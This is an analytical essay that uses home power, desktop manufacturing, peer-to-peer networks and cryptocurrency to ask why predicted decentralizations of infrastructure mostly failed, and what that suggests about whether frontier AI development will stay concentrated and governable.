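# Why predicted decentralizations of infrastructure mostly failed, and what this implies for governing frontier AI

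## The four forecasts and the argument drawn from them

Infrastructure is the shared equipment that provides a society's electricity, goods, communications and payments, together with the organizations that run it. During the twentieth century, large suppliers such as power companies, manufacturers, broadcasters and banks came to own most of it. Since the 1970s, engineers, investors and activists have repeatedly predicted that a cheap new technology would let people own the equipment themselves and do without the supplier. Four of these predictions, about home power, desktop manufacturing, peer-to-peer networks and cryptocurrency, attracted a lot of money and attention. Most of the infrastructure they concerned stayed centralized or became centralized again under new owners.

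The record matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a few companies now develop the most capable systems, and people disagree about whether that will last. If the earlier forecasts failed for reasons that also apply to AI, the number of developers should stay small, and a small number may be easier for governments to regulate. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right.

### Four forecasts

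The classic text on home power is *Energy Strategy*, an essay by the physicist Lovins (1976), who wrote that an affluent industrial economy could run to its advantage "with no central power stations at all". He estimated that only about 8 percent of American energy use required electricity, and that more efficient equipment could cut this to about 5 percent. Existing hydroelectric dams, together with generators at factories that already made steam, could supply that much, though he doubted that anyone would want to go so far for a long time. The idea came back in 2000 as "micropower". Dunn (2000), in *Micropower*, a paper for the environmental research group Worldwatch, judged that the large-scale model of electricity appeared to be collapsing. Both he and ABB Review (2000), the journal of a power equipment maker, pointed to the way personal computers had replaced mainframes. Venture funding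 for the field rose from under $30 million in 1995 to over $1 billion in 2000, according to Clement (2001), in *Micropower*. The utilities' trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, worried too. Kind (2013), in *Disruptive Challenges*, written for the institute, imagined customers with batteries leaving the grid as telephone customers had dropped their landlines. In 2025 small-scale solar, which includes rooftop panels, generated 93,000 gigawatt-hours in the United States, according to Peterson and Francis (2026), in *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025*. That was about 2 percent of the national total reported by pv magazine USA (2026).

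Bowyer (2004), *Wealth Without Money*, was the manifesto of desktop manufacturing, and it opens with Marx and Engels on workers who own no means of production. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, planned a desktop machine that would print plastic objects, including the parts for another such machine. Zuckerman (2007), in *Adrian Bowyer breeds machines*, reported a calculation from one of his talks. An injection-molding machine costs at least $40,000 and makes 10,000 combs an hour, but a machine that made one comb a day and also copied itself would overtake it within 18 days. This holds if the number of machines doubles daily, because after 18 doublings about 262,000 machines would each make a comb a day, while the molding machine makes 240,000. Bowyer then asked what would happen to factories, goods transport and money. Hobbyists and workshops did buy desktop printers, but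 factories still make nearly all the goods people use.

In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers exchange files or messages directly instead of going through a company's server. Schneider (2019), in *Decentralization*, counts the file-sharing systems Napster, Gnutella and BitTorrent as a decentralizing wave that rose just as large companies were trying to organize the internet around their own points of entry. Schrape (2019), in *Technology and the Promise of Decentralization*, traces the broader hopes from Nicholas Negroponte, who in 1995 expected the "centralist view of life" to become a thing of the past, to Yochai Benkler, who argued from 2002 that large groups of volunteers could produce information and culture without markets or managers. Broadcasters, publishers and record companies were supposed to lose their place. But a handful of technology companies came to run the services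 that most people use online. The enthusiasm also spread to electricity. Techdirt's *Electric Power*, a comment on a magazine story about micropower, ends with a wish for "a Napster for electricity".

Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of the cryptocurrency bitcoin, meant to remove central and commercial banks as intermediaries (Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman, *Decentralisation*, 2021). Many ordinary computers of roughly equal power would keep the record of payments together. Instead, large mining pools and exchanges took over much of the work. Ten years after Nakamoto's proposal, AVC's *Centralization vs Decentralization* (2018), written by an investor, said that fully decentralized systems had not yet arrived but expected them "in the not too distant future".

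The forecasters were partly right. Axios' *Decentralization crusades are the internet's "Groundhog Day"* points out that successive waves of computing did unseat the incumbents: Microsoft displaced IBM, and the first web companies displaced closed services such as America Online. But new giants took their places. Schrape finds the same chain of assumptions under most of these promises: technology will replace central coordination with networks of peers, so intermediaries will decline, and so power will become more equal. Forecasters seldom argued for the steps that lead from how machines are arranged to how power is distributed.

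### Location, ownership and control

Part of the trouble is that the word "decentralization" is vague. Schneider observes that decentralization is called for "far more than it is theorized or consistently defined", and suggests that the vagueness is useful because it lets people with different aims feel that they share a project. A workable definition is that a system is decentralized when many independent parties share it, but we still need to specify what they share. Phenomenal World (2019) argues that debates about the internet mix up its cables, protocols and applications. For infrastructure in general, it helps to ask separately where the equipment is, who owns it and who controls it, because a system can be decentralized in one of these respects and not in the others.

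A rooftop solar panel on a house that draws on the grid at night is decentralized in location, but not necessarily in ownership or control. The household may own the panel, but Kind noted that companies were already leasing panels to homes for no money down, and one company could own the panels on a hundred thousand roofs. Control is shared. The household decides whether to have a panel, the utility supplies the house after dark, and regulators largely settle what the household earns on its surplus. In 2013, 43 states had policies that typically let customers sell their surplus back at a favorable price. Kind's main advice to the industry was to get the tariffs revised, which would change what every panel was worth without changing the panels themselves. A household with enough storage to disconnect for good would no longer depend on the utility or its tariffs, and that prospect alarmed him.

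E-mail gives a different result. It runs on an open protocol, a published set of rules that any program may follow, so anyone can set up a mail server without permission. Suppose that nine users in ten have their accounts with one company. The protocol would be as open as before, but that company would decide what counts as spam, and a small server whose messages it rejected would lose nine tenths of its correspondents. David Rosenthal, an engineer who runs his own mail server, describes a milder version in *Decentralized Systems Aren't* (2024), on DSHR's Blog: running a server has become harder as a few large providers have grown. An open protocol at least lets users switch providers. They lose that option when a company's closed service displaces the protocol entirely, as WhatsApp did with the open chat protocol XMPP, an example from *Moxie Marlinspike on Decentralization* (2020), on the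 same blog.

Rosenthal's rule is that a system of this mixed kind is "only as decentralized as the least decentralized layer in its stack", where the stack is the set of parts that rest on one another. His example is internet addressing. Computers on the internet can in principle talk to each other directly, but they first have to find each other through the Domain Name System. This is a hierarchy of directories with a fixed list of root servers at the top and a single body, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, in charge of the top-level names.

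His own project also became centralized. LOCKSS, which he started with Vicky Reich, lets libraries keep copies of journals on their own machines and repair damaged copies by comparing them with other libraries' copies. But Stanford wrote the overwhelming majority of the software. To join, a library also had to know of another one already running a machine, and in practice the one they all knew was Stanford.

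Taken literally, the rule is too strict. A layer in few hands matters a great deal only when users depend on it and cannot replace it. Most bitcoin users in 2017 ran the same program, but its code is open, so anyone who distrusts the developers may copy and change it. That option may not protect users much, since Bodó and colleagues point out that networks rarely split successfully. A new network is costly to set up, and the split can leave one or both networks with too little support to survive. The rule is best used to find out where control has gone. Schneider's survey suggests that the search is usually worth making, because decentralizing one part of a system often seems to make centralization possible in another.

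### Counting the parties

Two measures make these comparisons more precise. Both are calculated from each party's share of some resource, such as machines, customers or chips, ranked from the largest share, *s*₁, downward.

The combined share of the largest *n* parties is simply the sum of the first *n* shares:

*C*ₙ = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties that together hold a majority, or the smallest *k* for which

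*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ > 50 percent.

Srinivasan and Lee proposed the coefficient for cryptocurrencies in their 2017 *Quantifying Decentralization*. A majority matters there because whoever controls most of the computing power behind bitcoin can override everyone else's version of the payment record. A low coefficient means few parties need to collude, or give in to pressure, for the system to fall under their control.

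Here is an invented storage network in which ten companies run the machines and three teams write the software.

| Layer | Shares (percent) | Largest three together | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 20, 15, 12, 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 5, 5 | 47 | 4 |
| Software | 60, 25, 15 | 100 | 1 |

The three largest machine operators hold 47 percent and the fourth brings the total to 57, so the coefficient for machines is 4. One software team has a majority by itself, so the coefficient for software is 1. Srinivasan and Lee score a whole system by its lowest coefficient, here 1, which amounts to a numerical version of Rosenthal's rule. If the two largest machine operators merged, the top three would hold 57 percent and the coefficient for machines would drop to 3. If those two already secretly had the same owner, the true figures would be 57 percent and 3, but the published figures would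 still be 47 percent and 4. Both measures depend on the parties being independent, which outsiders often cannot check.

Reporting the two measures together is useful because the coefficient is 2 both when the top two shares are 49 and 2 percent and when they are 26 and 25 percent. In the first case, the largest party needs only one small purchase to gain a majority.

The larger difficulty is deciding what to count. For bitcoin in 2017, Srinivasan and Lee calculated a coefficient of 5 for mining (the work of adding payments to the record), 5 for exchanges, 1 for the software that users run, and 456 for ownership of the coins, counting only holdings above about $500,000. They add that bitcoin scores 1 if one counts countries with substantial mining capacity instead of miners, because China alone had more than half of that capacity. They leave readers to decide which subsystems are essential.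 A Nakamoto coefficient of 3 for some industry therefore means very little unless one also knows which subsystem was measured and what unit was counted.

### The AI terms

The AI systems at issue are models whose behavior depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Training makes a model from data by adjusting the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both use compute, the processing done by computer chips, which people count in operations for a training run and in chips for a stock of hardware. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, so a model can stop being one when a better model appears. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, while anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model.

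The questions about location, ownership and control also apply to AI. Thousands of parties may hold copies of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them. But the developer alone decided how to train the model and whether to release it, and many users run their copies on chips rented from a large data-center company. Possession of the weights is therefore decentralized, training is centralized, and inference varies from one user to the next.

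### The argument

The investor Peter Thiel gave the most quotable version of the view that AI centralizes. "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist", he said at Stanford in January 2018, according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018). CTOvision quotes him more plainly from the same evening as saying "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing". When a questioner pressed him in 2019, he gave reasons that were mostly about surveillance, which Boing Boing quotes at length. He said that large stores of data let a government know more about people than they know about themselves, and that China loves AI and hates cryptocurrency. These reasons concern what AI does for whoever controls it. They could hold even if hundreds of companies trained frontier models, so they give little support to the idea that only a few ever will. Thiel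 also allows, in Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), the transcript of a conference talk, that the trend may turn back toward decentralization. His claim about cryptocurrency now looks weaker, because mining pools and exchanges have centralized much of it.

People who expect AI to spread mean different things by it. Futurist Speaker, a forecasting site, predicts that shortages of power, water and grid connections will push AI computing out of giant data centers and into small units, some of them on the outside walls of houses. This forecast is about where inference runs, and a single company could own every unit, much as a leasing company can own the solar panels on a whole town's roofs. A more serious challenge is the "meek models" argument that developers with modest budgets will nearly catch up as extra compute yields less and less improvement.

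The argument that leads from the four forecasts to a conclusion about AI policy has four premises:

1. The forecasts of decentralization failed.
2. They failed from causes that recur from one technology to the next.
3. Those causes act on frontier AI, and will keep it in few hands.
4. A public authority can govern what few parties hold.

If all four are true, governments can govern frontier AI. To govern an activity, in this sense, an authority must be able to see who is doing it, set conditions on it and stop it.

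The easiest premise to grant is that the forecasts failed, though "failed" can mean several things. Lovins described a choice more than he made a prediction, and RMI, the energy institute he co-founded, still treats that choice as open. *The Road Not Yet Taken*, which RMI published for the fiftieth anniversary of his essay, blames policymakers for again choosing large power plants and pipelines. Kind wrote to get tariffs changed, and people who act on a warning may prevent what it predicts.

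Recurring causes are harder to establish, since four technologies can fail for four unrelated reasons. Choosing only failed forecasts also biases the sample, so the proposed causes need to be checked against technologies that did spread. The personal computer is the obvious candidate because micropower's supporters cited it as their example in 2000. Even its decentralization was partial, because millions of people owned their machines but Microsoft controlled the software that most of them ran.

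Whether the same causes act on frontier AI probably depends on the layer. Training, possession of the weights and inference are separate layers, and a force that concentrates one may not affect another.

The history of the forecasts doesn't bear directly on the premise about governing. Electric utilities are an encouraging precedent, because they are few and large, and American regulators have overseen their prices since the first half of the twentieth century. But unlike a power station, a model's weights can be copied at almost no cost by anyone who obtains them. A government might therefore regulate the few companies at the frontier effectively and still lose control of a dangerous capability once a model that has it is available for download.

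## Home power: economies of scale and pooled demand

American industry once generated most of its own electricity. In the early decades, a factory, hotel or department store usually bought an engine and a generator and put them in the basement. The trade called this an "isolated plant" and called the utility's alternative a "central station". Dunn estimates that isolated plants' share of American electricity use rose from 50 percent in 1889 to 59 percent in 1907. Factories then switched quickly to utilities. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983), a history of factory electrification, reports that electricity made on site ran 64 percent of the motor capacity in American factories in 1909. By 1919, electricity bought from utilities ran 57 percent.

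Factories kept adding their own generators during that decade, but utilities grew much faster and won mainly by capturing new demand. Few manufacturers would scrap equipment they had already paid for. Utilities did better with firms putting up new buildings, including small firms that could not afford a power plant and had been renting power from a landlord's engine. Detroit Edison lent its customers motors and did the engineering and installation for free.

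### Larger machines and selective prices

The steam turbine gave utilities their economies of scale. It cost less per unit of capacity than a steam engine, and the cost fell faster as the machine got bigger. In a lecture to engineers at Yale, Samuel Insull, who ran Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, charted generating units that grew from 160 kilowatts in 1887 to 3,500 in 1902 and 35,000 in 1915 (Insull 1916, in *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution*). No single factory needed a machine that large. Alternating current extended the range of a power plant from a few miles to dozens, which let a utility reach enough customers to keep one in use (University of Texas Energy Institute, *The History and Evolution of the U.S. Electricity Industry*).

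Insull also thought that people who make electricity for a living do it better. His company had scrapped its first four large turbines to fit 12,000-kilowatt units into practically the same boiler room. The replacement cost more than a million dollars and, he thought, paid for itself in about three years. He said the New York Central railroad was still running the kind of machine he had scrapped, because electricity was "a mere side-show" for a railroad.

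Despite these advantages, a central station had to pay for wires. H. S. Knowlton, writing in an engineering magazine in 1907, mocked the "wretched load factors" of isolated plants but conceded that "the incubus of distribution cost" limited how low a utility could set its prices (quoted in Giberson). Utilities faced severe competition for factory customers and needed a way to offer them low prices without offering the same prices to everyone.

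Utilities adopted the demand charge, which bills a customer for the highest rate of use during the month as well as for total use. *Price Discrimination and the Adoption of the Electricity Demand Charge* (Neufeld, 1987) gives a typical example of $2.50 per kilowatt of the customer's peak plus 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A customer who peaks at 1 kilowatt and uses 300 kilowatt-hours pays $17.50, or 5.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A customer with the same peak who uses only 50 kilowatt-hours pays $5, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

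Economists had long seen the demand charge as a botched attempt to make customers pay for the capacity they required. It does this poorly, because a bakery whose use peaks at three in the morning, when most generators are idle, pays as much as a shop whose use peaks when everyone else's does. Neufeld argues that utilities adopted the charge to discriminate on price. A factory with steady demand could keep its own generator busy, so it had a better alternative to the utility than a shop that lit its lamps for two hours each evening. The demand charge gave the lower price to the factory, which was more likely to leave. Some of the central stations' success therefore came from pricing, although the turbine gave them room to cut prices.

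### Why sharing equipment saves money

The load factor that Knowlton complained about is a customer's or a system's average use divided by its peak capacity. It matters because the owner pays for a generator whether or not it is running. A year has 8,760 hours, so

capital cost per kilowatt-hour = yearly capital cost per kilowatt ÷ (8,760 × load factor).

If a kilowatt of equipment costs $20 a year in interest and depreciation, it adds 0.57 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour at a load factor of 40 percent, and 0.38 cents, a third less, at 60 percent.

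Insull promised Chicago that his company could cut the capital cost of power by a third if it had all of the city's possible business. Its light and power business came to 338,000 kilowatts, isolated plants had another 264,500, and the steam railroads would need 125,700 if they went electric. He reckoned that he had 46 percent of this total, at a load factor of 40 or 41 percent, and that with all of it the load factor would reach "upwards of 50 to 60 per cent." A load factor of 60 percent would cut the capital cost by about a third, but 50 percent would cut it by only about a fifth.

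Pooling customers raises the load factor because they peak at different times. Suppose a factory needs 100 kilowatts by day and 20 in the evening, and a theater needs the reverse. They need 200 kilowatts of generators if each has its own, but only 120 if they share. Insull applied the same reasoning to all the reasonably populous parts of the United States, assuming that every engine there switched to electric power. The separate peaks added up to between 68 and 70 million horsepower, but the combined peak would be about 47 million, so pooling would save nearly a third of the equipment.

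The principle holds even though he was selling something and his national figure was a rough extrapolation, because the peak of combined demand can never exceed the total of each customer's own peak. The saving is large when customers' demand peaks at different times and small on the hottest afternoon of the year, when they all run their air conditioners. The same arithmetic applies to any expensive equipment that people use unevenly, including the chips that run AI models.

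Pooled demand requires a shared network, but many suppliers can serve that network. Insull wanted only one supplier. He expected that a regulator would some day tell people who made their own power that they were wasting the country's wealth and "must stop". No such ban was needed, and by 1932 eight holding companies controlled three quarters of the investor-owned utilities. Since the 1990s, many states have separated power plants from wires and let independent companies compete to supply the same grid. This partly decentralized the ownership of generation, but the plants stayed large and the local wires remained monopolies.

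### Scoring the forecasts

Lovins knew the case for economies of scale but thought it no longer held. He wrote in 1976 that roughly half of an electricity bill paid for wires, meters, billing and administration, which a household system could avoid. Small systems would also lose less energy in transmission, need less reserve capacity to cover the failure of one big unit, and take less time to build. Above all, factories could mass-produce them. He calculated that a diesel generator built like a car engine would cost less than $40 per kilowatt, perhaps a tenth as much as a power station.

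His essay includes a chart, offered as an illustration, in which small-scale renewable technologies meet virtually all American energy needs by 2025. In 2025, fossil fuels supplied about 58 percent of the output of American power plants and renewables of all sizes about a quarter, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. His projection of demand was much more accurate. Rocky Mountain Institute (now RMI) (2012) pointed out that by 2012 the country was using half the energy it would have used at 1975 levels of productivity, close to his curve. Mass production did make solar panels cheap, too, but for solar farms as well as for roofs.

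The forecasts of 2000 were based on fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen or natural gas without burning it, and on microturbines the size of a refrigerator. The Economist's *The dawn of micropower* (2000) said of the world's reliance on big, distant power plants, "That will soon change". A few machines reached customers. In January 2001 a company installed a propane-fed fuel cell in a house near Ellsworth, Wisconsin, to supply all its electricity and much of its hot water. The fuel cell arrived late because the part that extracts hydrogen from propane needed more work. Clement, who reported on the installation, noted that natural gas had become expensive and that most such machines cost more per kilowatt than a central plant.

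The trade magazine EC&M reported that the Department of Energy hoped for up to 30 gigawatts of small generators by 2010. The department's statistical forecast was lower, at 13 gigawatts by 2020, or about 1 percent of national capacity. That forecast proved too low in the long run, though the growth came from a different technology. Small-scale solar alone had reached 59.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Those panels make up over 4 percent of American generating capacity but produce only 2 percent of the electricity because, as sunlight varies, they generate about 18 percent of what they could if they ran constantly at full power.

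The third version of the idea combined solar panels with batteries. Bronski, Creyts and colleagues (2014), in *The Economics of Grid Defection*, written for RMI, estimated when a building could disconnect entirely from the grid without paying more than it paid the utility. On their central assumptions, businesses in Honolulu had already reached that point, and businesses would reach it in 2025 in Westchester, New York, and in 2031 in Los Angeles. Houses would reach it in 2022 in Honolulu, 2037 in Los Angeles and 2049 in Westchester. The report's summary was bolder, saying that cost parity would likely come before 2030 for tens of millions of customers and that it "foretells the eventual demise of traditional utility business models".

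The mechanism behind that demise was the "utility death spiral". When customers leave, the utility spreads its fixed network costs over those who remain, so their bills rise and more of them leave. If fixed costs are half the average bill and a tenth of customers leave, the remaining bills rise by about 5.6 percent. For the spiral to accelerate, that increase has to drive out more than another tenth. This isn't guaranteed, and it is less likely if the people with the sunniest roofs and the most money leave first.

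Several analysts doubted the death spiral at the time. Moody's, the credit rating agency, expected regulators to protect a critical piece of infrastructure (The Bond Buyer). Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory argued that solar adoption limits itself, because each new panel adds power at hours when other panels already supply plenty, so its value falls and people stop installing more (Utility Dive). The Rocky Mountain Institute itself soon made a milder forecast. In *Solar-plus-Battery Systems Could Supply Majority of Customers' Electricity Needs* (2015), it predicted that customers would stay connected but buy much less. In some areas, the grid might provide as little as 3 percent of their power by 2040 (Energy-Storage.news, *Grid could provide just 3% of load in key US markets*).

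That last date is still far off. So far, defection has not stopped grid sales from growing. American utilities and other retailers sold 83 billion kilowatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024, nearly as much as the 93 billion that all small-scale solar produced. Knowledge Problem's retrospective *Economics of Grid Defection III* cites later research in which leaving had become potentially attractive in five states. Even there, matching the grid's price only gives a household a reason to consider leaving, because it would also have to find the money up front and take over the repairs.

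### The same panel on a roof and in a field

Solar farms in the United States generate more electricity than rooftop systems, even though both use much the same panels. In 2025 the farms generated nearly 300 billion kilowatt-hours, about 6.7 percent of all utility-scale generation and more than three times the output of small systems. The farms also produced about a quarter more per kilowatt of capacity, because developers choose sunny sites and mount many of the panels on frames that follow the sun.

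The difference in cost is larger. Lazard, an investment bank that compares power costs every year, estimated in 2024 that unsubsidized power cost between 2.9 and 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour from a new American solar farm and between 12.2 and 28.4 cents from a residential roof. Little of that gap comes from the panels. A rooftop company has to find each customer, design for each roof, get a permit and send a crew for a few kilowatts at a time, while a solar farm spreads the same tasks over thousands of times as much capacity. Lovins was right that mass production can beat large machines, but mass production didn't extend to installing the panels.

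Rooftop solar can still be a good purchase for a household because it replaces power bought at the retail price, which includes the cost of the wires. If the retail price is 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, of which 9 cents covers the network and other fixed costs, and the roof produces power at 15 cents, the household saves 2 cents on each kilowatt-hour it makes. The utility loses 17 cents of revenue but avoids only 8 cents of expense, so it must collect the remaining 9 cents from other customers, which leaves customers as a whole 7 cents worse off.

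Using 25 years of American data, Espiritu Argosino and Knittel (2025) found in *Renewables and Electricity Affordability* that utility-scale renewables were associated with lower residential electricity prices and rooftop solar with higher ones, which fits this account. Rooftop solar may have raised prices because tariffs moved fixed costs onto customers without panels. But these are correlations, and the sunny states that adopted rooftop solar may have had expensive power for other reasons.

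Tariffs and subsidies explain much of where and when Americans bought panels. California has about 34 percent of the country's small-scale solar capacity. As support weakened, installations fell in 42 states in 2024 and new residential capacity dropped 39 percent, according to The New Lede (2025), which attributes the change to policies that powerful utilities promoted. Congress then ended the 30 percent federal tax credit for home systems at the close of 2025. Utilities did fight home power, as its supporters say, but it also had generous policy support for many years, which brought it to 2 percent. The most generous policy, paying households the full retail price for surplus power, also depended on the grid, because it let them use the grid as a free battery.

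### What it costs to disconnect

A household that leaves the grid needs a battery large enough for the worst week of the year. For a house that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day, 7 kilowatts of panels at the average American output will match its use over a year, and a battery of about 15 kilowatt-hours will carry it through an ordinary night. If the panels yield a quarter of their average during a dark winter week, they supply 7.5 kilowatt-hours a day and leave the house 22.5 short. Over seven days the shortfall is about 158 kilowatt-hours, more than ten times the capacity of the overnight battery. The owner could instead buy four times as many panels, which would just meet the need even in that week.

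The costs of these choices in the table are based on $3,000 per kilowatt of panels and $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of battery, round figures close to recent American installation prices.

| Design | Panels (kW) | Battery (kWh) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to the grid | 7 | none | $21,000 |
| Off the grid, sized for an average day | 7 | 15 | $36,000 |
| Off the grid, larger battery for the worst week | 7 | 158 | $179,000 |
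| Off the grid, more panels for the worst week | 28 | 15 | $99,000 |

The system sized for an average day looks affordable but loses power every winter. The cheaper of the two reliable designs costs almost five times as much as staying connected to the grid, and the house wastes three quarters of what its panels can produce in a year. This is an extreme case of Insull's load factor problem. The grid avoids most of the expense because weather varies by location and its customers share reserve plants.

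Cheaper batteries would narrow the gap. At $200 per kilowatt-hour, the design with the large battery would cost about $53,000. A generator narrows it further, which is why many off-grid houses have one and why Bronski and colleagues allowed their commercial buildings to use a diesel generator occasionally. The owner then depends on fuel deliveries instead of the grid. Lovins had called the storage problem "largely an artifact" of collecting and redistributing energy that arrives spread out. His argument is reasonable for heat, because a hot-water tank is cheap. It works much less well for electricity, which people now want for far more purposes than he expected.

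### Where customers did leave

The argument so far assumes a grid that works and passes on its savings, and Pakistan's did neither reliably. The government had signed contracts that pay power plants whether or not they run, and it raised tariffs steeply to cover the cost. Households, farms and factories responded by buying cheap Chinese solar panels. Ember, an energy research group, counted 17 gigawatts of panel imports in 2024, in a country whose grid had about 46 gigawatts of power plants. As grid sales fell, the remaining customers had to cover more of the fixed payments, which is about as close to a death spiral as any large country has come. In 2025 the government moved to cut the price it paid for customers' surplus solar power from 27 rupees per kilowatt-hour to 10.

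South Africans bought solar panels mainly to have power during blackouts. Eskom, the state utility, estimated that private rooftop capacity rose from 983 megawatts in March 2022 to 4,412 megawatts in June 2023, when rolling blackouts lasted for hours on most days. Buying slowed after the blackouts largely stopped in 2024. These customers were comparing rooftop solar with a diesel generator or no power at all, so it did not have to be cheaper than a solar farm.

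Australia has a dependable grid but high retail electricity prices, and its installers charge far less than American ones for the same system. By the end of 2024, about a third of Australian homes had solar panels, and rooftop solar supplied roughly 12 percent of the country's electricity, six times the American share. Nearly all of those homes remain connected to the grid. They have decentralized where a good deal of power is generated and who owns the equipment, but control is still partly central because some states can order home systems switched off remotely.

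The newest departures from the grid are by very large customers. Developers of AI data centers can wait years for a grid connection, and some have arranged their own power instead. In July 2025 the health department in Memphis permitted 15 gas turbines, totaling 247 megawatts, at a data center built by the AI company xAI. The pipeline company Williams is building 400 megawatts of gas plants in Ohio to serve Meta. In late 2024 American Electric Power, a large utility, agreed to buy up to a gigawatt of fuel cells for data centers, about 100,000 times the capacity of the fuel cell in the Wisconsin house.

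A data center is well suited to being an isolated plant. It runs day and night, so its load factor is already high and it gains little from sharing equipment with customers who peak at other hours. It is also big enough to buy turbines of an efficient size. A house has neither advantage, so leaving the grid makes sense only where grid power is expensive or unreliable. When data centers leave, a handful of very large companies take over work that utilities used to do, so control of generation doesn't spread to many independent parties. Even with steady demand, a site on its own must buy spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance, while customers on a grid share them. Many developers therefore plan to use on-site power only until the utility can connect them.

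## Desktop manufacturing: general machines against specialized factories

A household that generates its own power has to make only one product. The forecasters of desktop manufacturing expected households to make almost everything.

Neil Gershenfeld, who runs the Center for Bits and Atoms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted in *Fab* (2008, first published in 2005) that "personal fabricators" would put the power of a car plant on a desk at home. According to a Publishers Weekly review, *FAB*, he expected people to design and make their own objects instead of shopping for existing ones. In an example from a profile by Karagianis, a user who wants a toaster downloads its description, feeds in the materials and pushes a button. But Gershenfeld also told CNN Money (2006) that the main use in rich countries would be "technology for a market of one". In *How to Make Almost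 Anything*, Gershenfeld (2012) conceded that mass production would always cost less per item, and said the goal was to make "what you cannot buy".

The same essay nevertheless claims that a computer-controlled milling machine costing thousands of dollars could pay for itself by replacing ten purchases from IKEA. If the machine cost $3,000, each replacement would have to save $300 after the cost of wood and the owner's time, and much of IKEA's furniture sells for less than that.

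Bowyer went further with RepRap, a printer designed to copy itself. He thought people would download and print an entire vacuum cleaner, while industry would mainly supply raw materials and a few standard parts, such as motors, microchips, steel screws and a power supply. RepRap couldn't print those parts, so if the number of printers doubled every day, factories would have to double their output of motors every day too. Someone would also have to assemble each printer. Bowyer expected users to improve the design until it needed fewer factory-made parts. Users did improve it, and many commercial printers descend from RepRap. But a company that sells a million printers can mold the plastic parts for less than its customers can print them, so self-copying never became the normal way to make a printer.

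Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, expected factories to become smaller and more numerous. In his book *Makers* (2012), he imagined "thousands of smaller firms picking off niche markets" in place of a few industrial giants, a passage that MIT Technology Review's *The Difference Between Makers and Manufacturers* (2013) quotes skeptically. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he could imagine "an explosion of micro factories" within ten years. In his talk *The Makers Revolution* (2013), he added that fast local production "will reverse the arrow of globalization". Yet he also said in the Wharton interview that "you don't even need a 3D printer", because online services let anyone hire a factory. Hiring a factory decentralizes control over what gets made, but doesn't change where the equipment is or who owns it.

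The engineer Eric Drexler had already described the extreme case in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which proposed machines that build products molecule by molecule, replacing "smoking factories with systems as clean as forests". In *Nanosystems* (1992) he worked out a desktop version that would make about a kilogram of products an hour. Such a nanofactory would build finished goods, including their motors and circuits, from cheap chemicals, and it could build another nanofactory. Nobody has made one. A working one would remove most of a factory's physical advantages over a home machine, but people would still depend on whoever supplied the designs.

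### How a printer builds an object

A typical home printer melts a plastic thread and squeezes it through a moving nozzle. Software first cuts a digital model into thin horizontal slices. The nozzle traces the lowest slice onto a plate, then each later slice on top of the one before. An object 10 centimeters tall has 500 slices if each is 0.2 millimeters thick, so at 30 seconds a slice, printing takes just over four hours. Doubling every dimension multiplies the volume by eight, and the print can then run for more than a day.

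Injection molding is much faster than 3D printing. A machine forces molten plastic into a metal mold, and the whole part sets at once, often in under a minute, but the mold can make only one shape. Because a printer's shape is in a file rather than a mold, it can make a comb and then a doorknob, but it must trace every object from the beginning.

strategy+business noted that most printers could handle only one type of material. Gizmodo's *Atoms Are Not Bits; Wired Is Not A Business Magazine* made the same objection to Anderson's early articles. Newer home machines can switch between several plastics and colors, but they can't print a motor or a heating element. Gershenfeld's toaster needs heating wire, a spring, a switch and a cord, which the owner would have to buy and assemble. Even the case is a problem, because polylactic acid, the commonest home-printing plastic, softens at about 60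 degrees Celsius. Printed parts also tend to split between layers, and many need sanding or have temporary supports that someone must cut away. Gershenfeld himself estimated that a well-equipped workshop might use a 3D printer for about a quarter of its jobs.

Most owners can't design parts either. Tan Wenjie, who runs a Chinese 3D-printing information site, says in *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, that ordinary users can't make their own models and need ready-made ones. Printer makers have responded with online model libraries and, more recently, AI tools that help users create their own. These tools may remove much of the design problem, but they won't increase a household's need for plastic parts.

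Suppose a family buys a $270 printer and makes five useful parts a year for five years, at three hours each. The printer runs for 75 of 43,800 hours, or less than 0.2 percent of the time, and costs $10.80 per part before plastic. A business that ran the same printer 20 hours a day for two years would make nearly 4,900 parts, at a machine cost of under 6 cents each. The difference comes from load factor, as it did for Insull, so pooled demand favors a central print shop over a home printer even for objects worth printing.

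### The quantity at which molding becomes cheaper

Molding has a high fixed cost for the mold and a low cost per part. Printing has no mold and a high cost per part. The two methods cost the same when

number of parts = cost of the mold ÷ (cost of a printed part − cost of a molded part).

Marketplace (2013) reported on a Los Angeles customer whose printed figurines cost $12 each to make. *Affordable Injection Molding Transforms Tinkerers Into Tycoons* describes Protomold, a service for small orders that charged from $1,495 for a mold and a couple of dollars or less per part. If a $1,495 mold could produce the figurine for $2, molding would save $10 per figurine, and the two methods would cost the same at about 150 figurines.

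| Number made | Printing, cost each | Molding, cost each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.00 | $1,497.00 |
| 10 | $12.00 | $151.50 |
| 150 | $12.00 | $11.97 |
| 1,000 | $12.00 | $3.50 |
| 5,000 | $12.00 | $2.30 |

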